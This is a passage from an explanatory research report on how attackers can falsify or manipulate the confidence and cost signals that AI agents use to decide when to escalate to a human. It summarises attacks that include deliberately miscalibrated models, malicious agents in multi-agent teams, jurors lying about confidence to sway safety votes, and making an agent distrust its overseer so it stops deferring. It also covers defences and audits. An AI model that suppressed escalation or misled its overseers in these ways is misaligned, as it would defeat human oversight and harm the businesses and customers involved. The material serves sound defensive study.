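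This is a forced escalation in which the attacker owns the system and pays for the extra reviews, but can still profit. Suppose the refund shop did the same to customers from one district. Each needless review would cost the shop $10, and each customer who gave up would save it a $40 refund, so the shop would profit if more than one in four gave up.

Rabanser and colleagues call their version of the attack Mirage. The owner retrains a working model so that, for a chosen group, the correct answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. For the loan model, which had two possible answers, the target probability for the correct one was about 60%. The model's answers stay correct, but a system with the refund agent's 75% threshold would send the whole group to review.

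The table shows how four models performed before and after Mirage.

| Model's task | Targeted group | Group's share of data | Accuracy in group | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 |
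| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 |
| Objects in photographs | Willow trees | 1.0% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. The calibration error at least doubled for every model, but part of that increase may have been avoidable. Willow trees make up 1% of the dataset, so they can add at most 0.01 to the average error over all pictures, yet that average rose by 0.116. Most of the increase presumably came from side effects on other pictures. An owner who avoided those side effects would be harder to catch.

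### Auditing a model without seeing it

A regulator could look for this attack by comparing the model's confidence with known outcomes. But the lender will want to keep its model secret, and if it ran the comparison itself, it could invent the results. Rabanser and colleagues' audit, Confidential Guardian, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data.

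The auditor supplies reference data, such as past loan applications with known outcomes. The lender commits to one model, so it can't swap in another during the audit. For each application, the lender proves that the confidence score came from that model. The protocol then tests the calibration of these scores. The auditor learns only whether the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence group is within a published tolerance.

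A lender could prove that it computed the confidence scores honestly even if it had built the model to give falsely low ones. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can always build a network that shifts its scores in a chosen region and behaves as before everywhere else. The low scores would be genuine outputs of the model, so exposing them as false would require comparing them with outcomes. A proof that the lender had trained the model honestly would rule out this manipulation, but existing methods for such proofs can handle only simple models.

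In the tests, the calibration plots showed a clear anomaly at the confidence level Mirage had targeted. The gap between accuracy and confidence there was 58 percentage points for the willow trees and 33 for the faces, but only 11 for the loans and 9 for the incomes. The targeted loan applicants alone had a gap of about 34 points between accuracy and the intended confidence, so applicants whose scores were genuinely uncertain probably fell into the same group and made the overall gap smaller.

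Auditors also can't use the same tolerance for calibration error on every model, because the honest face model had an average error of 0.067, more than twice the dishonest loan model's 0.029.

The proof takes about 0.42 seconds per loan application on a laptop, or seven minutes for 1,000 applications. The estimate for the face model is 333 seconds per picture, or almost four days for 1,000 pictures. The lender must also use the audited model on real applicants. It could prove this in the same way, which would take about as long per application.

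Confidential Guardian can miss the attack if the reference data contain too few people from the targeted group. Detection got worse on every dataset as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the data. A random sample of 1,000 loan applications would include only about 22 from the targeted group, so an auditor may need to guess which groups to sample more heavily. A Mirage attack that lowers confidence less is also harder to detect, though it separates the targeted group less cleanly from everyone else.

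An owner could even pass the audit by pooling cases, as the fraud-checking service did. For each targeted applicant, the owner would also report 60% confidence for three or four others whose outcomes the model can predict no better than a coin toss. The model would then be right about 60% of the time across the whole group.

### One bad agent among several

Companies often divide a job among several agents, which have to rely on each other's messages. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests how much damage one bad agent can do. The researchers built five teams of agents, including a travel-booking service and a small software company, and listed 238 harmful actions. In each run, they instructed one agent to appear to do its normal job while getting another to carry out a harmful action that the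 first could not perform itself.

The attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to comply. Nöther and colleagues also tried planting instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output, but found bad agents "much more effective", probably because a bad agent, unlike planted text, can send several messages and respond to objections. These tests measured harmful actions in general and did not give the agents a choice between acting and escalating. The list of harms includes refusing a user's request without good reason, which is similar to a forced escalation.

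Another common design gives the same task to several agents and has a manager combine their answers. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, attacked such systems on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Ten agents worked on each part of a task, and the attacker controlled two agents in one of these groups. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong when the attacker could see the other agents' answers but had prepared for a different way of combining them than the manager used. Each range covers five such preparations.

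| How the manager combines the answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| Picks the answer with the highest self-reported confidence | 43–94% |
| Picks the answer that a trained estimator rates most likely to be right | 53–83% |
| Picks the answer that several judge models score highest | 49–56% |
| Summarizes all the answers | 66–92% |
| Picks the answer most similar to the others (SecMAS) | 0% |

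The attackers' agents gave false answers as well as false confidence, so these figures don't isolate the effect of lying about confidence. Replacing self-reported confidence with a trained estimator did not clearly help. An attacker can write an answer to get a high score from an estimator or a judge model, just as it can claim to be certain.

Wang and colleagues' SecMAS defense ignores confidence and relies on agreement among the agents' answers. An attacker who controls two agents out of ten can't easily make a false answer resemble most of the others. The designer has to assume a maximum number of bad agents, and the defense failed when the designer assumed one but the attacker controlled two. It would also fail if the honest agents all made the same mistake. When only one agent handled each part of a task, an attacker who controlled that agent succeeded every time. A shop that relies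 on a single fraud-checking service has the same weakness.

### Votes weighted by self-reported confidence

Designers weight votes by confidence because a well-founded answer should count for more than a guess, but the benefit can be small. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment that compared equal votes, votes weighted by stated confidence, and votes weighted by confidence corrected for the models' usual overconfidence. The corrected weights did only slightly better than the other two methods.

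Weighting agents' contributions can give dishonest agents extra influence. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) warns that adversaries who obtain high weights can still dominate the group. If the weights depend on self-reported confidence, an agent can get a high weight by claiming to be certain.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses self-reported confidence to defend teams of agents against sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger sets them off. When one agent sends another an instruction that looks ambiguous or harmful, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it. The weight of each vote is the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. Across four agent frameworks and five models, DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks.

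The sleeper agents in these tests sent malicious instructions or code. Li and colleagues did not test jurors that lie about their confidence, but the formula shows how such jurors could overturn a majority. Suppose five equally trusted jurors vote on a harmful instruction, and the system blocks it if more than half the total weight is for blocking. Three honest jurors vote to block it, each with 60% confidence, for a total weight of 1.8. Two dishonest jurors vote to pass it, each claiming 100% confidence, for a total of 2.0, so the instruction goes through. If all votes had counted equally, the jury would have blocked it by three to two.

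Juries mostly see instructions that are hard to judge. Honest jurors should be least confident about these, so false certainty has the most influence on them. Trust scores may not correct this. An agent loses trust when the system judges that agent's own behavior unsafe, but the method doesn't check whether jurors' confidence matches how often their votes are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DynaTrust assumes most jurors are honest, but that assumption held in the example above.

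*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving self-reported confidence out of the decision. It presents the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), software that decides which claim to keep when agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory. CRT records each agent's stated confidence but scores the claims on how recent they are, what kind of evidence supports them and how reliable the agent has been on that subject. If two scores are within 0.05 of each other, CRT keeps both claims and leaves the conflict unresolved.

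In a test with synthetic data, CRT decided 58% of the conflicts and was right in 69% of those. A rule that always keeps the latest claim decided 97% and was right in 59% of those. If a wrong decision cost $40 and an employee settled each unresolved conflict for $10, 1,000 conflicts would cost about $11,300 with CRT and $16,200 with the simpler rule. Sending all 1,000 to the employee would cost only $10,000, because CRT's accuracy is below the 75% threshold. Jlassi and colleagues did not include lying agents in their comparison, so it doesn't show how much protection CRT gives against them.

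Researchers have listed many more threats from misbehaving agents than anyone has measured. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) cataloged 193, starting from about 1,700 that a generative AI model had suggested. Some involve the people who review escalated requests. Several agents might send so many requests for approval that a tired reviewer stops reading them. If the system approves requests automatically after a time limit, an attacker might submit one while the reviewers are away. Both threats are plausible, but the catalog doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

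### What an agent believes about its goal and its overseer

An agent's choice to escalate also depends on how sure it is about what people want and how much it trusts their judgment. Its training, instructions and records of past reviews shape these beliefs, so whoever controls those inputs can influence the choice without changing the confidence score for any given case.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action is harmful, and being switched off is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U.

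A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot doesn't wait, it does best to act when the average value of U is positive and to switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to the human is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

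The gain from waiting for the human is never negative, because the human allows the good outcomes and prevents the bad ones. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 3 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting immediately is worth 2.2 on average and waiting is worth 2.7. The difference of 0.5 is the average harm that the human prevents. The refund agent makes the same comparison but has to pay for the human's time.

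The next table applies the formula to a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1. A smaller standard deviation means the robot is more certain.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

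Halving the standard deviation of the robot's estimate from 1 to 0.5 removes about 95% of the value of deferring. The robot should still ask if asking is free, but if asking cost 0.05, it would ask at a standard deviation of 1 and act alone at 0.5. An attacker could therefore suppress the escalation by making the robot too sure of its estimate of the action's average value, without changing the estimate itself.

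The attacker could also make the robot distrust the human. The last column of the table assumes that the human is equally likely to make a mistake on every action, whether by stopping a good one or allowing a bad one. At a standard deviation of 1, the robot stops deferring to a human who makes no mistakes if the attacker convinces it that the human is wrong 8% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.5, an error rate of 0.5% is enough.

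An obvious objection to the model is that real people aren't perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by adding a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. For normally distributed beliefs, the value of deferring is then

(variance of U × the human's responsiveness to U) − (size of the mean × the chance of being overruled).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow an action when its value rises slightly. If the human's choices did not depend on U, the first term would be zero and the robot would only lose by waiting. Deferring to an imperfect human is still worthwhile if the robot is uncertain enough and the human's choices are responsive enough.

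Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate that a machine sometimes should not defer to a human with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A rule that the agent must always trust its overseer would therefore be a poor defense. But an agent that discounts bad overseers needs reliable evidence of which ones are bad, or an attacker can mislead it about a good one.

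Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, either. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Greater uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

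The model covers a single decision in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of new information. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Current language models may not follow this logic. The models that You and colleagues tested often consulted an expert even when doing so was certain to lose them points.

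### Telling an accident from a motive

A component can cause harm without a motive. A needless review costs the shop the same whether the model's owner planned it or the training data contained too few requests of that type.

Over many decisions, a source with its own aims can look different from one that is accidentally overconfident. A source that wants refunds paid has a reason to report figures just above 75%. If the shop's loss from a wrong refund rises to $50, the threshold becomes 80%, and the source then has a reason to report figures just above 80%. Accidental overconfidence wouldn't follow the threshold. The shop could test for this by changing the threshold and checking whether the figures for similar requests change with it.

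This test wouldn't expose a model like Mirage's, whose scores stay the same until the owner retrains it. A concentration of errors in one group doesn't prove intent either, because a model can be accidentally miscalibrated for a group that is rare in its training data. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation but doesn't by itself show that the owner lowered confidence on purpose. An investigator could compare the model with earlier versions. If confidence fell sharply for one group while accuracy for that group stayed the same, the owner would have to explain what changed in training.

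## Which decision rules limit the damage when the signals may be false?

The refund agent often can't tell whether a figure is true, mistaken or planted, but it can allow for all three by using a range instead of a single probability. Suppose the fraud-checking service reports that a refund is 95% likely to be right, but up to one in ten of its reports at that level could be worthless. The other nine-tenths contribute 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the probability that the refund is right. The true probability therefore lies between 85.5%, if every worthless report is for a wrong refund, and 95.5%, if every one is for a right refund.

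In general, if a share ε (epsilon) of the reports may be arbitrary, a reported p stands for any probability between

(1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε.

The range is always ε wide. With p at 0.95 and ε at 0.25, it runs from 0.7125 to 0.9625, which includes the agent's 75% threshold. The agent can no longer decide by comparing the probability with the threshold, and the rules that economists have proposed for such cases give different answers.

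### Worst-case cost and regret

The most cautious standard rule is to calculate each action's average cost at the probability in the range least favorable to that action, then pick the action with the lowest result. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its modern form in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. Escalating costs $10 at any probability. Acting costs most at the lower end of the range, where it averages (1 − 0.7125) × $40 = $11.50, so the agent should escalate. At an ε of 0.1, the same calculation gives $5.80, so the agent should act. The agent therefore acts only if the lower end of the range reaches the threshold.

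Since p can't exceed 1, the lower end can't exceed 1 − ε. An agent that follows this rule therefore never acts when ε is above 1/R, however high the reported confidence. 1/R is 25% for the refund agent, 10% when R is 10 and 2% when R is 50.

The rule can also cost more than it saves. In the 95% example with an ε of 0.25, escalating saves the shop $1.50 if a quarter of the reports really are false and hide wrong refunds, but wastes $8 if all the reports are true.

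Leonard Savage proposed a different criterion in 1951, now called minimax regret. Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice at the true probability, and the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smaller. Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye later developed the idea for choosing between treatments when the data narrow an effect only to a range. For the refund agent, the largest regret from acting is

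$40 × (0.75 − lower end),

and the largest regret from escalating is

$40 × (upper end − 0.75).

Acting has a maximum regret no larger than that of escalating whenever the midpoint of the range is at least 75%. In the example, the midpoint is 83.75%, and the maximum regret is $1.50 for acting and $8.50 for escalating, so the agent pays.

The table shows the reported confidence that each rule requires before the refund agent acts.

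| Rule | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | Never acts if ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the report | 75% | 75% | No limit |
| Worst-case cost | 83% | 100% | 25% |
| Minimax regret | 78% | 83% | 50% |

Randomizing reduces the largest regret further. If the threshold lies inside the range, the best probability of acting is

(upper end − threshold) ÷ width,

which is 0.2125 ÷ 0.25 = 85% in the example. The largest regret is then about $1.28 instead of $1.50. The 15% of requests that go to the employee also give the shop a random audit of refunds the agent would otherwise have paid. The shop should draw once per order, though. If it draws again at every resubmission, a customer who tries twice has a 98% chance of getting past the employee.

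None of these rules stops a fraudster who can write the confidence figure. At an ε of 0.1, even the worst-case agent pays any request marked 84% or higher, so the fraudster writes 99%. The rule guarantees that paying costs no more than a review on average, provided that ε is right for the requests that carry that figure. Suppose forgers write 10% of all reports and always claim 99%, while only a fifth of genuine reports do. Then 10 of every 28 reports of 99% are forged. If all the forged ones are for wrong refunds, paying costs about $14.50 a request, but an agent using an ε of 0.1 calculates a worst case of $4.36.

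### Where ε comes from

Engineers usually meet the worst-case rule as distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing the decision with the lowest average cost under the worst probability distribution in a set around the estimated one. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, connect the two traditions. For the kind of set used here, they prove that the worst-case cost is

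(1 − ε) × expected cost + ε × highest possible cost.

For the 95% report this gives 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $40 = $11.50, as before.

They note that ε can stand for the probability that a source is unreliable, but that nobody can estimate it from training data alone, because the contamination happens after that data is collected. They treat ε as a setting for how much protection to apply and tune it on held-out data. The shop could do somewhat better by confirming reports with the service through a separate channel. If it checks 59 randomly chosen reports of 95% and finds no forgeries, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% were forged. A business with an R of 50 must show that the rate is below 2%, which takes 149 checks with no forgeries. These checks cover only the period sampled, so they don't rule out forgeries by an intruder who arrives later.

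The right range also depends on which data are false. The formula above applies to false reports about current requests. Suppose the 95% instead comes from a record of 100 past refunds, of which an attacker may have invented 25. In the worst case, all 25 are among the 95 successes, so the true rate is 70 out of 75, or 93%, and the agent should still pay. Chen and colleagues describe the same contrast as adding bad outcomes versus deleting good ones. If a quarter of the record and a quarter of the current reports may both be false, the lower end of the range is 70%.

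Their experiments give some idea of the protection's benefits and drawbacks. In a test on classifying online comments, their method raised accuracy on the worst-handled group of comments from 2.2% with ordinary training to 51.6%, but lowered average accuracy from 89.1% to 82.8%. An existing robust method had already reached 45.6% on the worst group, so the allowance for contamination explains only part of the gain. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, their method gave the best balance of average cost and variability when 10% or 20% of the test data were contaminated. With no contamination, a large ε made the method too cautious.

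*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate range for each case instead of using a single ε. The range is narrow when the training data contain many similar examples and wide when they contain few. The decision rule takes the worst case over the range and can give extra weight to the largest losses. For the refund agent, judging each action by the average of its worst half of outcomes would be like doubling the cost of an error, which raises the threshold to 87.5%. At one extreme of the method's two settings, the rule becomes ordinary expected cost, and at the other, the agent considers only the worst outcome it can't rule out. The paper reports that the method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

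### When the costs are uncertain too

Suppose the shop knows only that a wrong refund costs between $30 and $60 and a review costs between $8 and $12. The worst case for acting is $60 × (1 − lower end), and the worst case for escalating is $12, so the threshold for the lower end is 1 − 12/60 = 80%. At an ε of 0.1, the agent still pays the 95% request, because the worst case for acting is $8.70, which is less than the $12 for escalating.

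An attacker could exploit this version because a wider range of review costs makes escalating look worse, so the agent acts more often. If someone persuades the shop that a review might cost as much as $30, the threshold falls to 50%. The shop can prevent this by having the agent act only if acting is cheaper under every combination of figures, which means comparing the highest error cost, $60, with the lowest review cost, $8. The threshold then rises to 87%, and the 95% request goes to the employee.

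Minimax regret is less strict. Even at an ε of 0.25, the agent pays the 95% request, because paying could be at most $9.25 worse than escalating, while escalating could be up to $10.88 worse than paying.

If an error could cost any amount, the worst case is infinite, and an agent that plans for it never acts. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using past data to learn a region that contains nearly all ordinary outcomes, taking the worst case only within that region, and bounding the remainder separately. A shop could get much the same protection by capping the error cost at the value of its largest order.

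### Caution is itself a lever

Under all these rules, the agent's choice depends on the width of the range, which an attacker may be able to increase without changing p. The worst-case agent stops paying the 95% request once ε passes 21%, and the minimax regret agent stops once it passes 44%. An attacker could deliberately forge reports clumsily so that the shop notices and raises ε past these thresholds. For a shop with 1,000 such requests a week, this would raise weekly costs from $2,000 to $10,000. At an R of 50, the worst-case agent stops acting on any request if the shop catches the attacker forging slightly more than one report in fifty and sets ε to match.

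A single customer can manipulate a range that is calculated separately for each case. In Löhr and colleagues' method, the lower end of the range for a 95% estimate is about 88% if the training data contain the equivalent of 100 similar examples, and about 62% if they contain 10. The range includes every probability that makes those examples at least one-twentieth as likely as the best estimate does. A customer could therefore force an escalation just by making the request unusual. The classifier in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) has a similar weakness. It calculates lower and upper bounds on its uncertainty and abstains if its uncertainty limit falls between them, so anything that raises only the upper bound can turn an answer into an abstention.

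Escalating an unusual request is often sensible, and the shop loses at most $10 each time. But an attacker can trigger these escalations as often as the shop lets them submit requests.

### Signals that are vague on purpose

A sender can also widen the range by how it designs its signals. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) gives the example of a drug company that wants a physician to prescribe its brand instead of a generic whose quality is uncertain. The company sponsors a test of the generic and reports the data, but is vague about how the data were produced. Any result could then mean that the generic works or that it doesn't, so a physician who prepares for the worst always prescribes the brand.

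Suppose the service wants the refund agent to send requests for review, and it marks each request red or blue. Red means a right refund and blue a wrong one under one possible code, and the other code reverses the colors. A third party picks the code, and nobody knows the odds of either choice. If the agent's prior that a refund is right is 90%, it would pay every refund without a signal, at an average cost of $4. When it sees red, the refund is certainly right under one code and certainly wrong under the other, so the agent's probability that the refund is right ranges from 0 to 100%. Paying could cost $40, so the agent escalates. It does the same when it sees blue, so every request goes to the employee at $10, even though the colors give the agent no information about whether a refund is right.

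Ordinary persuasion could send only 40% of these requests to review. Vague signals let the service achieve its full aim and leave the shop worse off than it would be with no signal.

Beauchêne and colleagues prove the result for any sender who always prefers the same action, if that action has the best worst case for the receiver. Escalating meets this condition because it costs $10 whatever the truth is. The proof also requires that the sender commit to the set of codes without controlling which one applies. The receiver must update separately under each code and consider only the worst result. An agent that gave the two codes equal odds would stay at 90% and pay.

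The trick can't make a worst-case agent escalate less often than ordinary persuasion can. Such an agent pays only if the probability is at least 75% under every code. At a prior of 60%, no single code can reach that threshold for more than 80% of requests, which is the limit for ordinary persuasion.

The midpoint version of minimax regret has no such protection. In an example from Beauchêne and colleagues, a receiver decides by the midpoint of the range, with a prior of 50% and a threshold of 87.5%. Vague signals raise the share of cases in which the sender gets its way from 57% to 67%. The refund agent does worse. Suppose its prior is 60% and it knows that the service follows either a lax code, which labels almost every request "safe", or a strict one, which labels all the right refunds and a sixth of the wrong ones "safe". A "safe" request is then about 60% likely to be right under the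 lax code and 90% under the strict one. The midpoint is 75%, so the agent pays. If the service is using the lax code, the agent pays nearly every request, at a cost of about $16 a request. Beauchêne and colleagues show that the sender can duplicate its messages to get close to the result of the code it prefers, whichever code the third party draws.

### Would a careful agent fall for it?

The red and blue labels work only on an agent that decides after it sees the color. An agent that decided beforehand could compare complete plans. Paying regardless of color would cost $4 under either code, while escalating regardless of color would cost $10. The agent would therefore plan to pay, but after seeing red it would want to escalate instead. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and they disagree about whether a rational receiver would show it.

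Cheng (2025) finds in *Ambiguous Persuasion* that the sender gains nothing from vagueness if the receiver fixes its plan before any message arrives and both sides judge by the worst case. The proof uses the fact that a plan that is best against a whole set of codes is also best against some single code in the set, so the sender could have announced that code openly and done at least as well. Cheng's *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* extends the result to a receiver whose prior is a range, for problems with two possible facts and two actions, such as the one the refund agent faces.

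Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, study receivers who dislike ambiguity less intensely. A receiver who sticks to its plan is never worse off than with no signal. When the receiver has only two actions to choose from, the sender again gains nothing. With three or more, the sender can sometimes gain, although in some of those cases the receiver does too.

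By contrast, *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) argues that the receiver in the original model can be consistent. It gives the receiver a wider, "rectangular" set of initial beliefs, which contains every combination of the beliefs it might hold after each message. With those beliefs, always choosing the safe action is the best plan from the start. For the refund agent, however, the wider set must include the possibility that every refund is wrong, even though, according to its records, 90% are right. That seems a serious drawback if the records are sound. Cheng cites a 2023 experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which most people facing this kind of problem chose the action that was best in advance.

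The dispute is easier to settle for software because the operator can decide which kind of receiver to build. Cheng mentions programming an algorithm in advance as one way to stick to a plan. The shop could list what the agent will do after each possible signal, calculate the worst-case cost of the whole list, and disconnect the source if ignoring it would cost less. A language model that decides how to respond to each signal as it arrives doesn't have this protection.

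The check also limits how many reviews a vague source can cause. Escalating a correct refund wastes $10 and escalating a wrong one saves $30, so a plan that costs no more than $4 a request can include at most three needless reviews for every wrong refund it catches. If 10 in every 100 refunds are wrong, the plan can include at most 40 reviews per 100 requests, 30 of them needless, which is the same limit as for ordinary persuasion. This limit, too, holds only if the agent's prior is correct.

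### Too many escalations make the agent act more

The $10 cost of a review assumes that the employee has time. If an attacker floods the queue and the shop has to pay overtime, a review might cost $20, which lowers the threshold from 75% to 1 − 20/40 = 50%. The agent used to send the 60% request with the blurred photograph to the employee. Now it pays the request, because paying costs $16 on average, less than the $20 review. By forcing many escalations, the attacker has stopped the agent from escalating a request that needed review.

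Cautious rules don't prevent this, because at an ε of 0.1 the 60% request has a range of 54% to 64%, all of it above the new threshold. Caution may even speed the process up, since an agent that escalates more fills the queue sooner. If the employee also gets tired and misjudges one request in ten, escalating costs $24 and the threshold drops further, to 40%.

The agent is right that a review costs $20, so its mistake is more likely to be about p. The 60% figure describes blurred photographs in a normal week. If half of those that arrive during the flood come from the attacker's false claims, the true figure is 30%, paying costs $28, and the agent should escalate even at $20. A shop that updates its review cost during a flood should therefore update its probabilities too.

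Alternatively, the shop can fix the number of reviews and keep the threshold where it was. Suppose the employee can handle 200 reviews a week and normally gets 150 requests at 60%. An attacker adds 250 false claims that look even worse, at 50%. If the employee takes the most doubtful requests first, the attacker's claims fill all 200 places. If the agent pays the other 200 requests, the attacker collects $2,000 on 50 false claims, and the usual doubtful requests go through unchecked. If those 200 requests wait, the shop pays nothing it shouldn't, but about 90 customers who are owed refunds have to wait too.

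Quotas per source make the review queue harder to flood. If each customer can have two requests a week reviewed, an attacker needs 100 accounts to fill a queue that handles 200 a week. Requests over the quota have to wait, because if the agent paid them without review, a fraudster could use up the quota with two hopeless claims and collect on the third. Quotas delay customers with many honest returns, such as small businesses, and they do little where new accounts are free.

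The shop can also cap the number of "doubtful" labels it accepts from the fraud-checking service. If one refund in ten is normally wrong, the cap might be 150 per 1,000 requests. A hostile service could put all 150 labels on correct refunds, but that would add at most $1,500 to the shop's cost without the signal, compared with $6,000 if the service could send every request to review.

The last table compares the rules at an ε of 0.25 where a figure depends on it.

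| Rule | Attacks it resists | Attacks that still work | Price when every signal is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the reported figure | None | Any false figure | None |
| Ignore the signal | All false signals | False records behind the prior | The whole value of the signal, such as $6 a request at a prior of 60% |
| Worst-case cost | Suppressed escalation, if ε is right for each reported figure | Widening the range; vague signals that force escalation | Almost $10 on a request near 100% |
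| Minimax regret, midpoint | Moderate widening of the range | Vague signals in both directions | Up to $3.33 a request |
| Minimax regret, randomized | Attacks that need a certain outcome | Resubmitting until the draw succeeds | Up to $1.88 a request on average |
| Worst-case plan fixed in advance | Vague signals, beyond what ordinary persuasion achieves | False records behind the prior | Any signal that fails the worst-case check |
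| Fixed review capacity and quotas, with waiting | Flooding from a few sources | Flooding from many accounts | Delays for customers with many honest requests |

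## Which system designs keep attackers away from the signals?

Even a cautious decision rule depends on the confidence and cost figures it receives. The system's designer can also control who writes those figures and limit the effect of false ones.

### Costs that no message can change

The easiest defense is to keep cost signals out of the model's prompt. The shop stores the $10 review cost and the $40 error cost in a settings file, and ordinary software compares the agent's confidence with the threshold. A fake policy notice in a refund request can't change the cost ratio, even if it misleads the model. Because an attacker can't also alter the costs, they have to distort the confidence figure more to change the agent's decision.

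The shop's system stays almost as useful, because the shop's costs rarely depend on what a customer writes. But someone has to keep the settings up to date, and an intruder or employee who can edit them can still lower the threshold for every request. Attackers can also still influence the confidence signal, because it has to depend on the request.

### Tracking where each piece of data came from

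Information-flow control limits what untrusted text can do after it enters the system. Software labels each piece of data by its source and enforces fixed rules about which data may influence which actions. The model cannot ignore these rules the way it could ignore the reliability labels discussed earlier.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, Prudentia, which builds on an earlier system, FIDES. In the refund shop, Prudentia would work as follows.

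The shop first decides which sources to trust. It might trust its order database and the courier's delivery records, but not customers' messages. When a message arrives, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate, quarantined model can read the message and answer questions about it, but its answers are also untrusted, so the software hides them in the same way.

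Suppose a customer sends a message saying that a parcel never arrived. The agent finds the order through the customer's login and sees in the courier's record that the courier lost the parcel. It can decide to pay without reading the customer's message. Before the payment goes through, the software checks that the decision and the amount both depend only on trusted data. They do, so the agent pays without asking anyone.

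A claim about damaged goods is harder because the agent needs the customer's description. The agent can open the variable to read it, but the software then treats everything the agent decides as untrusted. The payment fails the check and goes to the employee, however confident the agent is. The check doesn't use a model, so planted text can't manipulate it.

The agent can also ask a person to endorse data before the agent reads it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. The person then has to judge the whole email, so a careless endorsement does more harm than a careless approval of one action.

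### How many actions can run without approval?

Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy by counting the human approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes, and by calculating the share of tasks it completes with no approvals, or with at most a given number. The table shows GPT-5's results on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without approval | Total approvals |
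|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The first two agents differ only in the labels, so the labels let about 22% of the consequential actions run without approval under the security rules. Prudentia needed far fewer approvals because its planning model takes the rules into account and tries to finish tasks without reading untrusted data.

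That takes a capable model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did. Prudentia cost 4 to 6 cents a task with GPT-4o, while the basic agent with labels cost about 1 cent or less, but even 6 cents is very little compared with a $10 review.

These runs contained no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful action sent for approval. They did test attacks using WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text, while many refund requests would require it to read some.

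Counting approvals also can't show whether the agent asked at the right times. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines two measures that can. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorized actions that a system carries out without escalating, and it rises when an attacker suppresses escalations. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases that a system escalates although it had the authority to act, and it rises when an attacker forces escalations.

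### A trusted source can still be wrong

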